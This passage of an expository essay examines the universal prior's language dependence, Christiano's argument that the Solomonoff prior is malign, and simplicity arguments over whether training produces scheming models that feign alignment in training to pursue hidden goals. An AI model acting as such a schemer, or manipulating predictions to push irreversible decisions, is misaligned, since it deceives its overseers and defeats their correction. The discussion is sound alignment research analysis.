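The proof uses an interpreter that lets U run V's programs. If the interpreter is a bits long, putting it in front of V's shortest program for x gives a program for U that prints x, so K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + a. Similarly, an interpreter of b bits that lets V run U's programs gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + b. The two complexities therefore never differ by more than the larger of a and b. The smallest bound that holds for every string is the language constant for the two machines.

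If the constant is 5,000 bits and the string has a complexity of a billion bits, changing the language changes the complexity by at most five parts in a million. But the constant depends on the machines, and someone can choose a machine with a particular string in mind. Take any string s and any universal machine U, and build a machine V that works as follows:

1. If the first bit of the program is 0, print s and halt.
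2. If the first bit is 1, run the rest of the program on U.

V is universal because it can run every program for U with one extra bit. On V, the string s has a one-bit program. This program is easy to prove minimal, since a program of zero bits would be the beginning of every other program, and no valid program can be the beginning of another. So a minimality claim that cannot be proved in one language can be easy to prove in another.

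The invariance theorem still holds, because an interpreter that lets U run V's programs must contain a description of s. If s is complex on U, the interpreter is long and the language constant is large. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, notes that for a given string, the difference between two machines chosen after the string "can be literally anything".

### When tens of bits decide the comparison

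The language constant can affect a comparison between two hypotheses even when there is a lot of data, because the comparison depends on the difference between their lengths. The common response that the constant becomes negligible as the data grow applies to the complexity per bit of data.

Suppose hypothesis A takes 500 bits on U and hypothesis B takes 540. The universal prior based on U then gives A about a trillion times as much weight as B. On V, A might take 560 bits and B 530, and the prior based on V would then give B about a billion times as much weight as A. If the interpreters between U and V take a and b bits, the gap can move by up to a + b bits. Even if both interpreters are a few hundred bits long, the invariance theorem doesn't guarantee that a 40-bit advantage will survive a change of language.

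More data help only if the hypotheses make different predictions about them. If hypothesis A gives each new observation twice the probability that hypothesis B does, A gains one bit per observation, and a few hundred observations outweigh the choice between these two languages. But if A and B fit everything observed so far equally well and differ only in their predictions for new situations, more of the same kind of data won't change the gap between their scores. Arguments that training favours deceptive models concern models that perform equally well in training, so the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the language objection seriously when he assesses those arguments.

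*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) gives a small example in which the choice of programming language changes which hypothesis has the shorter program. After ten 0s, one hypothesis is that the sequence continues with 0s forever, and another is that it switches to 1s. In Python, the program that prints only 0s is shorter. In a language with a basic instruction for "ten 0s, then 1s", the program that switches is shorter, and the prior may make 1 the more probable next bit.

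There is no agreed test for excluding such a language as unnatural. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an attempt by Markus Müller, who considered a random walk from machine to machine in which shorter interpreters make a move more likely. If the walk had stable long-run frequencies, these could serve as weights for the machines, but Müller found that no such frequencies exist. Leike and Hutter also consider allowing only machines that have short interpreters to and from a reference machine. That would limit the bias, but someone would still have to choose the reference machine.

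### Priors that trap an agent

For pure prediction, a bad choice of language does limited harm. If a deterministic program generates a sequence, the number of mistakes a predictor using the universal prior makes is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's complexity. Changing the language therefore adds at most a fixed number of mistakes, although that number may be large.

Leike and Hutter show that AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed, has no such protection. AIXI uses a universal prior over all computable environments and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. For rewards between 0 and 1 and any computable policy, such as "do nothing", they build a prior that gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it.

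Suppose the agent's prior combines this punishing environment with an ordinary universal prior, weighted 100 to 1. While the agent follows the policy, both predict the same observations, so the evidence never changes that ratio. If the agent deviates, it expects a reward of at most 1/101, or about 0.0099, so it will keep following the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. An agent with such a prior could go on predicting only every third bit correctly in a guessing game, which is worse than random guessing.

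The mixture is still a universal prior, because every computable environment keeps some weight. Running an ordinary program on the corresponding machine takes only about 7 extra bits. An interpreter that runs the corresponding machine's programs on an ordinary machine has to contain a description of the policy, so it may be much longer.

Another of Leike and Hutter's constructions scrambles the agent's actions so thoroughly that, for an agent with a fixed lifetime, every policy has the same expected reward. The results show that universality alone doesn't prevent such behavior. They don't show that an agent based on Python or LISP would behave this way, since Leike and Hutter regard the machines behind both priors as unnatural. Forcing the agent to explore reduces the dependence on the prior, but requires it to take actions it expects to be very damaging or dangerous.

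### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of the universal prior have an answer to language dependence and another to uncomputability. Neth argues that the two don't work together.

The answer to language dependence is convergence. Each universal prior gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other universal prior gives it. It follows that they agree about which events have probability zero, once one adjusts them to be proper probability distributions. By a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962, two such priors will almost certainly come to agree as they receive the same data. (The theorem sets no deadline, and Sterkenburg notes that there are exceptional sequences on which two universal priors never converge.)

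The universal prior is uncomputable, so a real system can only approximate it, for example by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time. Longer searches give better approximations.

However, computable approximations need not converge with one another. Neth relies on an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always adding the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, or a 0 if the probabilities are equal. A program can generate this sequence, but the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half. The predictor therefore gives the whole infinite sequence probability zero.

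Different predictors can have different blind spots of this kind. For a predictor that treats every bit as a fair coin flip, Putnam's method produces an endless row of 0s. That predictor will give the next 0 a probability of one half forever, while another computable predictor may be certain of the sequence and give each 0 a probability of one. Two approximations to the universal prior may likewise disagree about which sequences are possible, and then the convergence theorem doesn't apply. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that one such predictor must give some probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as they see more of the same evidence.

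The influence of the language is therefore guaranteed to fade only under a prior that no physical system can compute, and approximations to that prior carry no such guarantee. The method of approximation can also make a lasting difference, even if everyone agrees on the language. Accepting only approximations that converge would help, but those approximations would all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance. That is a substantive assumption about the world, which the universal prior was meant to avoid.

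A referee for Neth's paper suggested that an agent could hold the exact universal prior as its actual beliefs and use approximations only to calculate and report them, so the approximations' failure to converge would not matter. Neth accepts that this would work if an agent could hold such a prior, but doubts that a physical system can represent or act on an uncomputable one. The referee's suggestion seems adequate for arguments about the exact prior as a mathematical object, since nobody has to compute it. It is less helpful for defending the claim that a trained network shares the universal prior's properties because the network approximates that prior.

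Sterkenburg shows that for any computable method of prediction, one can choose a universal machine and a set of limits under which the method counts as an approximation to the universal prior. Calling a system an approximation to that prior, without specifying the machine and the limits, therefore gives almost no information about how the system predicts.

### Whether the universal prior justifies Occam's razor

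The universal prior favours short programs, and it eventually predicts well whenever the data come from a computable source. Sterkenburg (2018) concluded in *Universal prediction* that Occam's razor can't be justified by arguing that the prior predicts well because it favours short programs.

According to the later chapter, the guarantee of success depends only on giving every computable hypothesis some weight. If a prior gives a hypothesis weight w, and we score predictions by the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the prior's total score is worse than the hypothesis's by at most −log₂ w bits. For a weight of 2⁻³⁰, the prior loses at most 30 bits, however long the sequence. The proof doesn't depend on whether the hypothesis received that weight because its program is 30 bits long or because someone happened to like it.

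The link with program length also depends on how one defines the prior. The usual definition feeds fair coin flips to a universal machine, so programs of equal length are equally likely. Sterkenburg points out that other computable sources of randomness, such as a biased coin, produce the same class of priors. If the coin lands 1 nine times out of ten, length no longer determines a program's weight. A program of ten 1s then has a probability of about 0.35, while a program of ten 0s has a probability of one in ten billion.

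One could object that every prior over infinitely many hypotheses must favour some of them, since the weights can't sum to more than one. Sterkenburg accepts a version of this point. Any prior corresponds to a code in which a hypothesis of weight w takes −log₂ w bits, so every prior favours hypotheses that are short in its own code. But then the advice to prefer simple hypotheses excludes nothing until someone picks a code, and picking one amounts to assuming something about what the data will be like.

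This leaves open whether a particular preference for simplicity works well on real data. Some researchers have found that certain neural networks favour functions that a standard compression program can shorten. Sterkenburg considers this finding interesting and possibly significant, but treats it as evidence of one particular bias, and thinks we still need to explain how well that bias works on different kinds of data.

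## The argument that the universal prior is malign, and what could be checked in it

The universal prior gives weight to every program that fits the data, including programs that simulate whole worlds. In a 2016 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that agents in these worlds might control much of that weight and use it to mislead anyone who relies on the prior. His argument concerns the exact, uncomputable prior, which ignores how long a program runs. Xu (2020) filled in the steps and gave rough numbers for them in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

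### Agents inside a short program

Suppose people connect a camera to a computer, use the universal prior to predict the camera's next bits, and base important decisions on the predictions. The argument has five premises:

1. Some very short programs simulate entire universes.
2. In some of those universes, intelligent agents evolve and gain control of much of their surroundings.
3. The agents discover that their universe has simple laws, so programs that simulate it and print part of its state have noticeable weight in the universal prior. They also work out where people use that prior, and for which decisions.
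4. The agents make the printed part of their universe match the data that people have seen so far, and then continue it with a false prediction at a moment when this pays.
5. Their programs are short enough, compared with the other programs that fit the data, to hold much of the weight.

For the first premise, Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. Hobbyists who compete to write short code have programmed it in 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu allows 8 more bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for a rule that reads off one cell at regular intervals, for a total of about 16 bytes with the shortest version. His range for a universe that produces agents is 10 to 1,000 bytes. The agents may need billions of years to evolve, but the prior does not give programs less weight for running longer.

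The shortest program that predicts a camera's output could work by simulating another universe. Xu uses a made-up language, python^10, to show how such an indirect program could be the shortest. It works like Python except that the programmer must type every character outside quotation marks ten times. For almost any task, the shortest python^10 program puts an ordinary Python program in quotation marks and runs it. If python^10 had some safety feature that Python lacks, nearly all of its shortest programs would bypass it.

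Xu also argues that a program that predicts correctly and later lies needs no extra code for the lie, so lying doesn't make it longer than one that only predicts correctly. The program contains only the laws of a universe and a rule for reading part of it, and the agents in that universe decide what to do with that part. For example, if the people ask which computer program to run next, the agents could answer with one that serves the agents' own aims.

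### The comparison in bits

The rival to all this is a straightforward description of the camera's data. It needs P bits for the physics of our universe, including its starting conditions, and L bits to locate the camera in it and say how to read its data. The agents' program needs S bits for their universe and the rule for reading it. It also pays T bits because the agents have many data streams they could imitate, and only a fraction 2^(−T) of their efforts go to this one. The agents' program is shorter in effect when

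S + T < P + L.

Suppose the agents picked streams from all possible universes, favouring simple ones in the same way as the prior does. Then singling out our camera would cost them P + L bits too, and they would always lose by S bits. But they have no reason to imitate streams that nobody uses. If only a share 2^(−a) of the weight belongs to streams that feed important decisions made with the universal prior, ignoring the rest saves them a bits, so T = P + L − a. The condition becomes

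a > S.

Participants in the debate call this saving the anthropic update. The complexity of our physics and the cost of finding the camera drop out, and what matters is whether the saving pays for the agents' universe. With 1,000 bits for P, 500 for L and 300 for S, all chosen for illustration:

| Saving a | Straightforward description | Description through agents | Which has more weight |
|---|---|---|---|
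| 40 bits | 1,500 bits | 1,760 bits | The straightforward one, by a factor of 2²⁶⁰ |
| 300 bits | 1,500 bits | 1,500 bits | Neither |
| 400 bits | 1,500 bits | 1,400 bits | The one through agents, by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ |

Xu's estimates disagree on whether the agents would save enough bits to offset those needed to specify their universe. He guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that suits a given group of agents, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together these save about 30 to 40 bits, while the simplest universe with agents that he considers takes 80 bits to specify. He also suggests that the observations contain at least a megabyte of information implying that someone is making an important decision with this particular prior. If the agents did not have to specify just a thousandth of that, they would save 8,000 bits,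 enough to offset even the most complex universe he considers. But much of that megabyte may be detail about the user's world that the agents would still have to specify, and Xu admits that the estimate has problems.

Christiano's guess for S was lower. He thought agents of this kind might hold more than a millionth or a billionth of the weight among programs that do anything interesting, which corresponds to 20 or 30 bits. If so, a saving of 40 bits would be enough. A change of programming language can easily reverse margins this small, and Xu expects agents to concentrate on users whose language happens to give the agents' universe a short description.

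### What a run of the programs could confirm

The first premise is easy to certify, since anyone can write a program for the Game of Life and count its bytes. The second is harder. A long enough run might show agents evolving, and a record of it would certify the premise for anyone who could recognise them, but Xu doesn't give a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life. His 8 bytes are enough to describe any of the roughly 18 quintillion patterns in a square of 8 by 8 cells, and he guesses that one of them would work. We also can't expect to certify that a given pattern never produces agents, because the Game of Life can simulate any computer, so no general method can determine what will eventually appear in it.

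The third and fourth premises are also claims about what happens in particular programs. If a program simulates agents who copy the camera's data and then add a false prediction, a finite record of the run would prove it, though producing that record would take an absurd amount of computing. But the record of a program that has been right so far contains no evidence that it will go on being right.

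The fifth premise compares weights. For predictions, the relevant weight of some data x is the total over all programs whose output begins with x, whether or not they stop there:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that one can run all programs in parallel and add a program's weight to a total whenever it finishes printing x. The total is always a proven lower bound on M(x), and it rises towards the true value. No computable procedure converges to M(x) from above, for the same reason that none converges to K(x) from below.

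One could seek an upper bound by starting from 1, the most that the weights of all programs can add up to, and subtracting the weights of programs that print something else. This leaves in the programs that run forever and print nothing. A 20-bit program of this kind has a weight of about a millionth, far more than that of any program likely to account for a camera's data. Someone can subtract it too by proving that it never prints anything, but such proofs are not available for every program of this kind.

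Chaitin's theorem limits the upper bounds that a theory can prove on M(x). A program of n bits that prints x contributes 2⁻ⁿ to M(x), so proving that M(x) is below 2⁻ⁿ also proves that every program for x is longer than n bits. The earlier example theory can't prove that any string has a complexity of at least 5,025 bits, so it can't prove that any data have a weight below 2⁻⁵⁰²⁴. If the shortest program for a megabyte of camera data is two million bits long, the data's true weight is probably not far from 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theory could prove lower bounds close to that figure, but its upper bounds would remain larger by a factor of almost 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

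Here, a program is malign if its output is controlled by agents who want to influence whoever uses the prior, and ordinary otherwise. Certifying by enumeration that malign programs hold most of the weight behind x requires a lower bound on their weight that exceeds an upper bound on the weight of ordinary programs. Certifying that ordinary programs hold most of the weight requires the same two bounds with the classes swapped.

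The ceiling applies to each class separately. A version of the search program in Chaitin's proof can look for upper bounds on the weight of ordinary programs alone. It contains no agents, so it is itself an ordinary program, and it limits the upper bounds provable for that class. Adding a simulated universe of manipulative agents who take over the output once x is complete gives a similar limit for the malign class, higher by roughly the length of the added universe. Enumeration therefore cannot certify data as either "malign" or "benign" when their weight lies far below these limits.

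Predictions have the same difficulty. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is M(x1)/M(x), and running programs raises the estimates of both numbers. Suppose that after a year, programs that continue with a 1 have a combined weight of 3 units and programs that continue with a 0 have 1 unit, so the estimate is 75 per cent. A week later, a short program that continues with a 0 finishes printing the past data and adds 12 units. The estimate falls to 3/16, or about 19 per cent. Leike and Hutter prove that no procedure approaches these probabilities steadily from below or from above. As with K(x), the estimates eventually settle on the right value, but nobody can tell when one is close.

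The limits don't rule out every proof about malign and ordinary programs, because a proof need not enumerate them. Suppose someone showed how to convert every malign program for x into an ordinary program for x that is at least 20 bits shorter, with no two malign programs converted to the same ordinary one. The ordinary programs would then have at least a million times the total weight of the malign ones, even if neither total were known. A similar conversion in the other direction would prove the prior malign. Nobody in the debate offers such a conversion in full.

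There is also no general test for whether a program is malign. For any program q, one can write a second program that predicts the camera data by ordinary means while running q on the side. If q ever halts, the second program lets manipulative agents in a simulated universe choose its output. The second program is malign exactly when q halts, so a general test for malign programs would also decide which programs halt, which is impossible.

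Xu describes the argument as "closer to an existence claim than a for-all claim", because a single simple universe with interested agents would be enough. But he adds that the universe must be simple relative to the other programs that predict equally well, so the argument is also a claim about all of those programs, and one example of such a universe would not prove it.

### Agents who cannot compute the prior either

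In 2024 the blogger nostalgebraist questioned the third premise. The agents live inside a program, so they can only do computable things, and the universal prior is uncomputable. They can't work out its predictions, or simulate a universe where people have a device that gives those predictions exactly. If the people they want to influence use a computable approximation instead, the agents may understand it, but it is unclear whether they can affect it. A practical approximation would favour programs that give answers quickly, and the agents' program has to simulate billions of years of a universe first.

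Self-reference is another problem, because an approximation that accounted for the agents would have to run their program. When the agents simulated the approximation's user, they would then also be simulating themselves, far more slowly than they actually run. By the time the simulation reached the moment they wanted to influence, that moment might be in their own past.

One reply is that manipulating a process is much easier than carrying it out. If a government consults ten experts, one of them can guess how officials will decide whom to trust and exploit this without building a copy of the government. Another reply is that theorists often reason about an ideal case first and correct for reality later. Nostalgebraist answered that some idealisations leave out what matters. A model of air flow that ignores the thin layer of slow air next to a wing gives the wrong forces on the wing, however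 thin the layer is.

Charlie Steiner described a partial way around the problem in 2022. The agents could simulate a universe until just before someone first consults an exact device. Everything up to that point can be computable, including the data the person is about to enter, so the agents can copy those data and add the continuation they want. To continue past the device's answer, they can try every possible answer, with a penalty of one bit for each bit of the answer. Every other program incurs the same penalty, because the answers are effectively noise for all of them. This explains how the agents could find a target, but they would still have to foresee which answer would bring about what they want.

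Steiner had expected his calculation to show that the prior was not particularly malign, but the result changed his mind. He estimated that the two descriptions differ mainly in how many bits they need to specify the user. If only one person in the universe ever consults the device, the agents need almost no bits to specify that person among its users, while the straightforward description needs enough bits to specify them among everyone similar. In the notation used above, a is then large. If everyone similar consults the device, a is close to zero and the predictions are probably safe. The risk is greatest for the first person to use the device for a momentous decision.

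He nevertheless concluded that the result was "not a big deal" for AI safety. Nobody has such a device, and the methods people use instead are not influenced by universes they lack the compute to simulate.

### What the adversaries would need

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) moves in the same direction as Steiner. He had assumed that using the universal prior amounts to reasoning well, so that if it gave weight to manipulative simulators, people should take them seriously too. He changed his mind because the prior contains no assumption that its data reach a computer run by someone. Under the prior, the data might equally come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, and a straightforward description needs extra bits to rule these out. Agents who only want to influence decision makers ignore stars and dust from the start, and this is a concrete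 source of the saving in bits.

Wyeth calls the agents' universe Adversaria and the user's universe Predictoria, and he discusses a comparison by Wei Dai in which both have the same laws of physics. The laws therefore take the same number of bits to specify, so the two sides can differ only in the bits needed to specify each universe's starting conditions and to point to either the real planet or a simulation of it. If pointing to one simulation takes about as many bits as pointing to the real planet, a trillion simulations together have about a trillion times the real planet's weight in the prior, an advantage of about 40 bits.

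Wyeth replies that a full description of a simulation must also specify when the agents intervene. Fewer than 2ⁿ moments have descriptions shorter than n bits, so moments with short descriptions become rarer as time passes. Each such moment that passes without an intervention is evidence against the simulation. A user of the prior should eventually learn that no intervention is coming, but this could take many years. Until then, the fear of an intervention might affect important decisions.

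He also lists what the argument demands of Adversaria:

- It must be simple to describe.
- Intelligent life must evolve there, since a program that spelled out intelligence directly could use it to locate the user without Adversaria.
- Life must evolve fairly soon, because pointing to a very late time may cost too many bits.
- Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing universes that they can never visit.
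- They need enormous computing power.
- They may have to coordinate with rival civilisations that want something different.

Predictoria, for its part, must be computable and preferably simple, and someone there must be able to reason about Adversaria.

Some of these demands can be met with fewer bits than they seem to need. Xu suggests that a hundred rival civilisations could each act with a probability of one in a hundred, a penalty of less than seven bits for each. A late start need not add many bits either, since some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

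### Sampling the same worlds without agents

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, by Cohen and Hutter, considers a system that learns to predict what a human would do. Cohen and Hutter reject the idea that agents inside the system's hypotheses could take control of it. Part of their case is that hypotheses with and without such agents need the same number of bits to locate the data, which is why P and L cancelled above. They think Christiano is mistaken to suggest that needing these bits leaves room for the agents.

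Their main objection accepts the saving and gives it to a harmless rival. Whatever collection of important, exploitable worlds the agents choose from, some program chooses from that collection directly, without simulating any agents. If it takes D bits to define the collection, the three descriptions compare as follows:

- the straightforward description: P + L
- the description through agents: S + P + L − a
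- the direct choice: D + P + L − a

With the earlier figures and a saving of 400 bits, the description through agents takes 1,400 bits. If D is 200 bits, the direct choice takes 1,300 bits and has 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight, and its predictions contain no inserted lies. Cohen and Hutter consider D clearly smaller than S. They point out that intelligence alone doesn't lead agents to broadcast imitations of other worlds, because the agents would also have to be willing to use the resources without ever learning whether it worked. They add that if the description through agents were the simplest, we should believe it about our own lives.

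Christiano had anticipated a rival of this kind. He expected D to be large because defining the prior and its important uses within a program takes many bits, while agents that evolve from simple laws can work these out themselves. Michael Cohen had replied in an earlier exchange that agents have no such advantage, since a universe that can produce them can also produce a simple computation that does the same job.

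Nobody has written either program, and writing both would give only upper bounds on D and S, which wouldn't settle which is smaller.

Cohen also argued that agents couldn't know which part of their universe the program prints. In one example, the program's printing rules have 80 entries with three options each, and nothing inside the simulated universe reveals which options apply. Guessing them all correctly would take about 127 bits. Christiano answered that most of those rules print rubbish, and that reading a camera on Earth also takes a very particular rule. The agents could prepare many likely places at once, such as the most energetic events in their universe, and ignore the rules they can't exploit. He thought this made them more likely to be read than a camera whose builders never considered what the program prints.

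### A few well-timed errors

Sterkenburg shows that the universal prior's loss can exceed that of any computable predictor by only a limited amount, which depends on that predictor's weight in the prior. This seems to rule out lasting manipulation, because each time the manipulating agents lie, their hypothesis loses weight relative to the true one.

Suppose the true description has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the prior's total log loss can exceed that of the true description by at most 1,000 bits. A lie that gives the true outcome a probability of one in a thousand adds about 10 bits to this excess. The guarantee therefore allows about a hundred such lies, and it doesn't restrict when they occur. A commenter on Wyeth's post pointed out that agents can predict perfectly for as long as they like and save their errors for decisions that matter. One lie may be enough if it persuades people to do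 something irreversible.

Acting on the predictions can also weaken the guarantee. If people's decisions depend on an uncomputable prior, the data that follow may depend on it too, and there may then be no computable predictor that does well on those data. The prior would still do nearly as well as the best computable predictor, but it might predict poorly.

### The argument without the universal prior

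Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the argument without program lengths. He imagines people consulting an honest, superintelligent oracle during a dispute with an alien civilisation. They ask whether their president will approve of the outcome in ten years if they go to war, and if they surrender. War looks better on ordinary grounds. But the oracle reasons that simulating an oracle at such a moment takes few resources, so there may be millions of simulated oracles for every real one. It concludes that it is probably in a simulation whose makers want to influence real oracles. If civilisations like the aliens are more common than civilisations like ours, the simulators probably favour the aliens and would make surrender appear to turn out well. The oracle therefore predicts that the president will approve of surrender.

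In this version of the argument, running many simulations plays the role that having a short program plays in Christiano's. This version is hard to check for a different reason. It depends on how many simulations civilisations run and what those civilisations want. Chaitin's theorem doesn't apply to these factual questions, but people on Earth have almost no evidence about them.

Matolcsi thinks the main mistake is asking for probabilities without regard to what is at stake. Suppose the odds are a million to one that the oracle is in a simulation, but a decision in the real world affects a billion times as much. The real case should then count a thousand times more in the decision. People would avoid much of the trouble by asking the oracle which choice has the better expected consequences. He doubts that the problem will matter in practice any time soon, because building a truthful oracle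 is hard for more ordinary reasons.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, agrees in a review of Xu's essay that the argument does not depend on the universal prior, but considers the threat more serious than Xu does. She says the threat requires a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses framed directly in terms of the system's own observations, and enough reasoning power to work out which civilisations would run simulations. She expects any powerful system to prefer simple explanations, and thinks it dangerous to rely on the system lacking that reasoning power. Her preferred remedy is to change the hypotheses so that they describe the world and are no longer penalised separately for specifying the system's place in it.

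### A claim about what is plausible

Christiano never offered a proof, but wrote that agents of this kind were probably the largest part of the universal prior when someone uses it for a meaningful decision. According to Cohen and Hutter, he considers the argument only possibly correct for the advanced AI systems that people will actually build. These are judgements of probability, which people can make without a certificate, as they do when they believe that a long record of coin flips has no short program.

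The lack of a proof counts against a claim only if a proof would probably exist were the claim true. By running programs, we could not certify that the prior is malign even if it were, or that it is benign even if it were. This failure is equally likely in both cases, so it favors neither. Evidence about S, a and D can shift the odds. Examples would be a very small universe in which something like life evolves, or a short program that picks out important decisions without simulating anyone.

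## Simplicity arguments about deception in trained networks

A model with almost any ambitious long-term goal, such as filling the universe with hydrogen, would have a reason to give helpful answers in training, because bad answers would lead the training process to change that goal. AI safety researchers call a model a schemer if it performs well in training as a means to goals of its own that extend beyond training.

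In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger turned this into an argument about simplicity. An honest model must have the goals its trainers intended, which may be complicated, whereas a schemer can have any of a huge number of goals, some of which are probably very simple. If training favours simple models, it should therefore favour schemers.

The simplicity argument assumes what Hubinger calls low path dependence, where training runs produce similar models and the general biases of the training method determine what those models are like. He also considers high path dependence, where runs can produce very different models depending on the route each one takes.

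### The simplest schemer and the simplest honest model

In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith lays out the comparison for four kinds of model that could all score well in training. For each kind, one looks for the simplest goal that would do:

- the goal the trainers specified, for a model that pursues exactly that
- the simplest wrong goal that happens to earn full reward, for a model that learned it by accident
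- the simplest way of wanting reward on the current task, for a model that seeks reward
- the simplest goal that makes scheming worthwhile, for a schemer

Finding a working schemer would show only that the simplest schemer has a description no longer than that one's. To conclude that schemers are simpler than honest models, one would also have to show that every honest model that does as well in training has a longer description than the schemer that was found.

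This is a lower bound on a whole class of programs. The example theory used earlier can't prove that any string has a complexity of 5,025 bits or more, so it can't prove that every program that fits the training data takes millions of bits. A bound that covered only the honest programs might avoid this limit. Chaitin's proof needs a search program that belongs to the class being bounded, and we can't tell whether one does without an exact definition of "honest".

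Hubinger's own analysis compares models without needing their absolute lengths. He divides a model into a world model, an optimisation procedure and a goal, and adds up the complexity of the three. He assumes that the first two parts are the same in every kind of model, so replacing an honest model's goal with a simpler one that motivates scheming produces a shorter schemer. To use invented numbers, if the world model takes 10 million bits, the optimisation procedure a million, the honest goal 60 and the scheming goal 15, the swap saves 45 bits. If this swap works on every honest model, the simplest schemer is shorter than the simplest honest model.

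A simplicity argument for deception has to work on every honest model, or at least on the shortest. Carlsmith points out that a schemer must reason about why reward is useful to it and when to stop cooperating, which an honest model can skip. If this reasoning adds 100 bits and the schemer's simpler goal saves 45, the honest model is simpler.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope raise a more basic objection. They doubt that training produces a separate "goal slot" at all, since networks trained as a whole for a task generally do better than networks assembled from reusable parts. If an honest model's motives are spread through all its weights, it has no separate goal to swap out. Such a model might also be shorter than any model built from three parts, and ruling that out requires the lower bound that the swap was supposed to avoid.

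### How much a simpler goal saves

Hubinger measures simplicity by how long the code would be if someone rewrote the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. This measure is close to Kolmogorov complexity. Carlsmith often prefers to count the parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. Training has to divide a limited number of parameters among different uses, so an algorithm that needs fewer leaves more for other things that raise the reward. He finds this the most convincing reason to think that training favours simplicity.

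The number of parameters an algorithm uses is not the same as the total number of parameters in the network. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) reports that the network that did best on new data had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one able to fit the training set. Choosing the smallest network by Occam's razor would therefore have given worse results on new data. Carlsmith leaves open how to count the parameters an algorithm uses.

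He does estimate how many are at stake. GPT-4 had, on his assumption, about a trillion parameters, and it could handle a great many concepts as complex as honesty. Suppose that at most 1 per cent of the parameters represent such concepts and that there are at least 10,000 of them. Then

1% of 1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1,000,000,

so a concept like honesty takes at most about a million parameters on average. If the simplest goal for a schemer took a single parameter, leaving honesty out of the goal would save 999,999, or roughly a millionth of the model. Carlsmith considers this figure conservative.

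It also overstates how much simpler a schemer is, because a schemer needs the concept of honesty too. It must represent what its trainers want in order to pretend to share that goal. Both models therefore need the concept in their world models, and they differ only in the extra complexity required to turn a known concept into a goal. Hubinger speaks of a "pointer" to the concept, and Carlsmith doubts that a pointer to a complicated concept has to be longer than a pointer to a simple one. For example, someone who understands both pleasure and *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty, may not need more brain capacity to pursue *wabi-sabi* than to pursue pleasure.

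Pointers could still differ in length if the model stored its concepts in something like a numbered list. In Carlsmith's illustration, the specified goal is at position 12,634 and wanting reward is at position 35,364. Writing those numbers takes about 14 and 16 bits. If some goal that leads to scheming is among the first hundred entries, 7 bits are enough to point to it, which is 7 to 9 fewer than the other two goals need.

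For an upper estimate, he supposes that the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a quadrillion, so 50 bits are enough to give each one its own label. If the honest goal has a label of roughly average length and each bit takes one parameter, the schemer saves at most about 50 parameters, one twenty-billionth of the model.

How much a 50-bit saving matters depends on how training selects models. If simplicity matters because it frees parameters that can be used to get more reward, 50 in a trillion should make almost no difference. If the probability of a model halves with every extra bit, as it does under the universal prior, saving 50 bits makes the schemer about 10¹⁵ times as likely. Carlsmith believes that Hubinger has something like the second account in mind, with training picking models in proportion to their simplicity, but Carlsmith doesn't assume it is true. His estimates are good evidence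 that the saving is a tiny share of the model, but not that it has little effect on which model training selects.

If training strongly favoured simple goals, and "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, training should also produce models that pursue that goal even if every training task was about collecting gold coins. Carlsmith is sceptical of that prediction, and most stories about schemers give them goals with some connection to their training. Such a connection could arise if concepts that come up often in training become simpler to use as goals. But the specified goal and the reward come up more than almost anything else, so this would favour the honest model and the reward seeker too.

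If training keeps simplifying a model's goals, a model whose goal isn't already the simplest can't protect it by behaving well in training, so it has less reason to scheme.

### A gap that a change of language can reverse

A gap of 7 or 50 bits between two goals can easily be smaller than the language constant, so a change of language could reverse which goal is shorter. The honest goal is shorter in a language with a basic instruction for "do what the user meant", but the hydrogen goal might be shorter in a language with a basic instruction for "maximise". More training data would not distinguish the two models, since both behave the same way on it.

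The claim "schemers have simpler goals" is therefore incomplete until someone names the language, and the argument works only if training favours that language. Carlsmith is unsure when the constant matters to this argument, and suspects that many discussions rest on a tacit assumption that all the measures track an objective simplicity.

Counting parameters removes some of this freedom, since the network's architecture takes the place of the language and engineers have already chosen it. It also puts the question outside Chaitin's theorem, because a network of fixed size and finite precision has finitely many parameter settings. In principle, one could search them all for the setting that encodes an honest model with the fewest parameters. That search would take more computation than anyone could carry out, and one would first need a definition that distinguishes an honest model from a schemer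 by its parameters.

### The same reasoning applied to overfitting

A counting argument similar to Hubinger's does not rely on simplicity. Its premise is that many goals lead to scheming and few lead to honesty. If so, schemers outnumber honest models among the possible models that score well, and training will probably produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope respond with a parody of this argument. A network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, but a network that merely fits the training set can do anything on other inputs. By the same reasoning, more networks overfit than generalize, so training should nearly always produce one that overfits.

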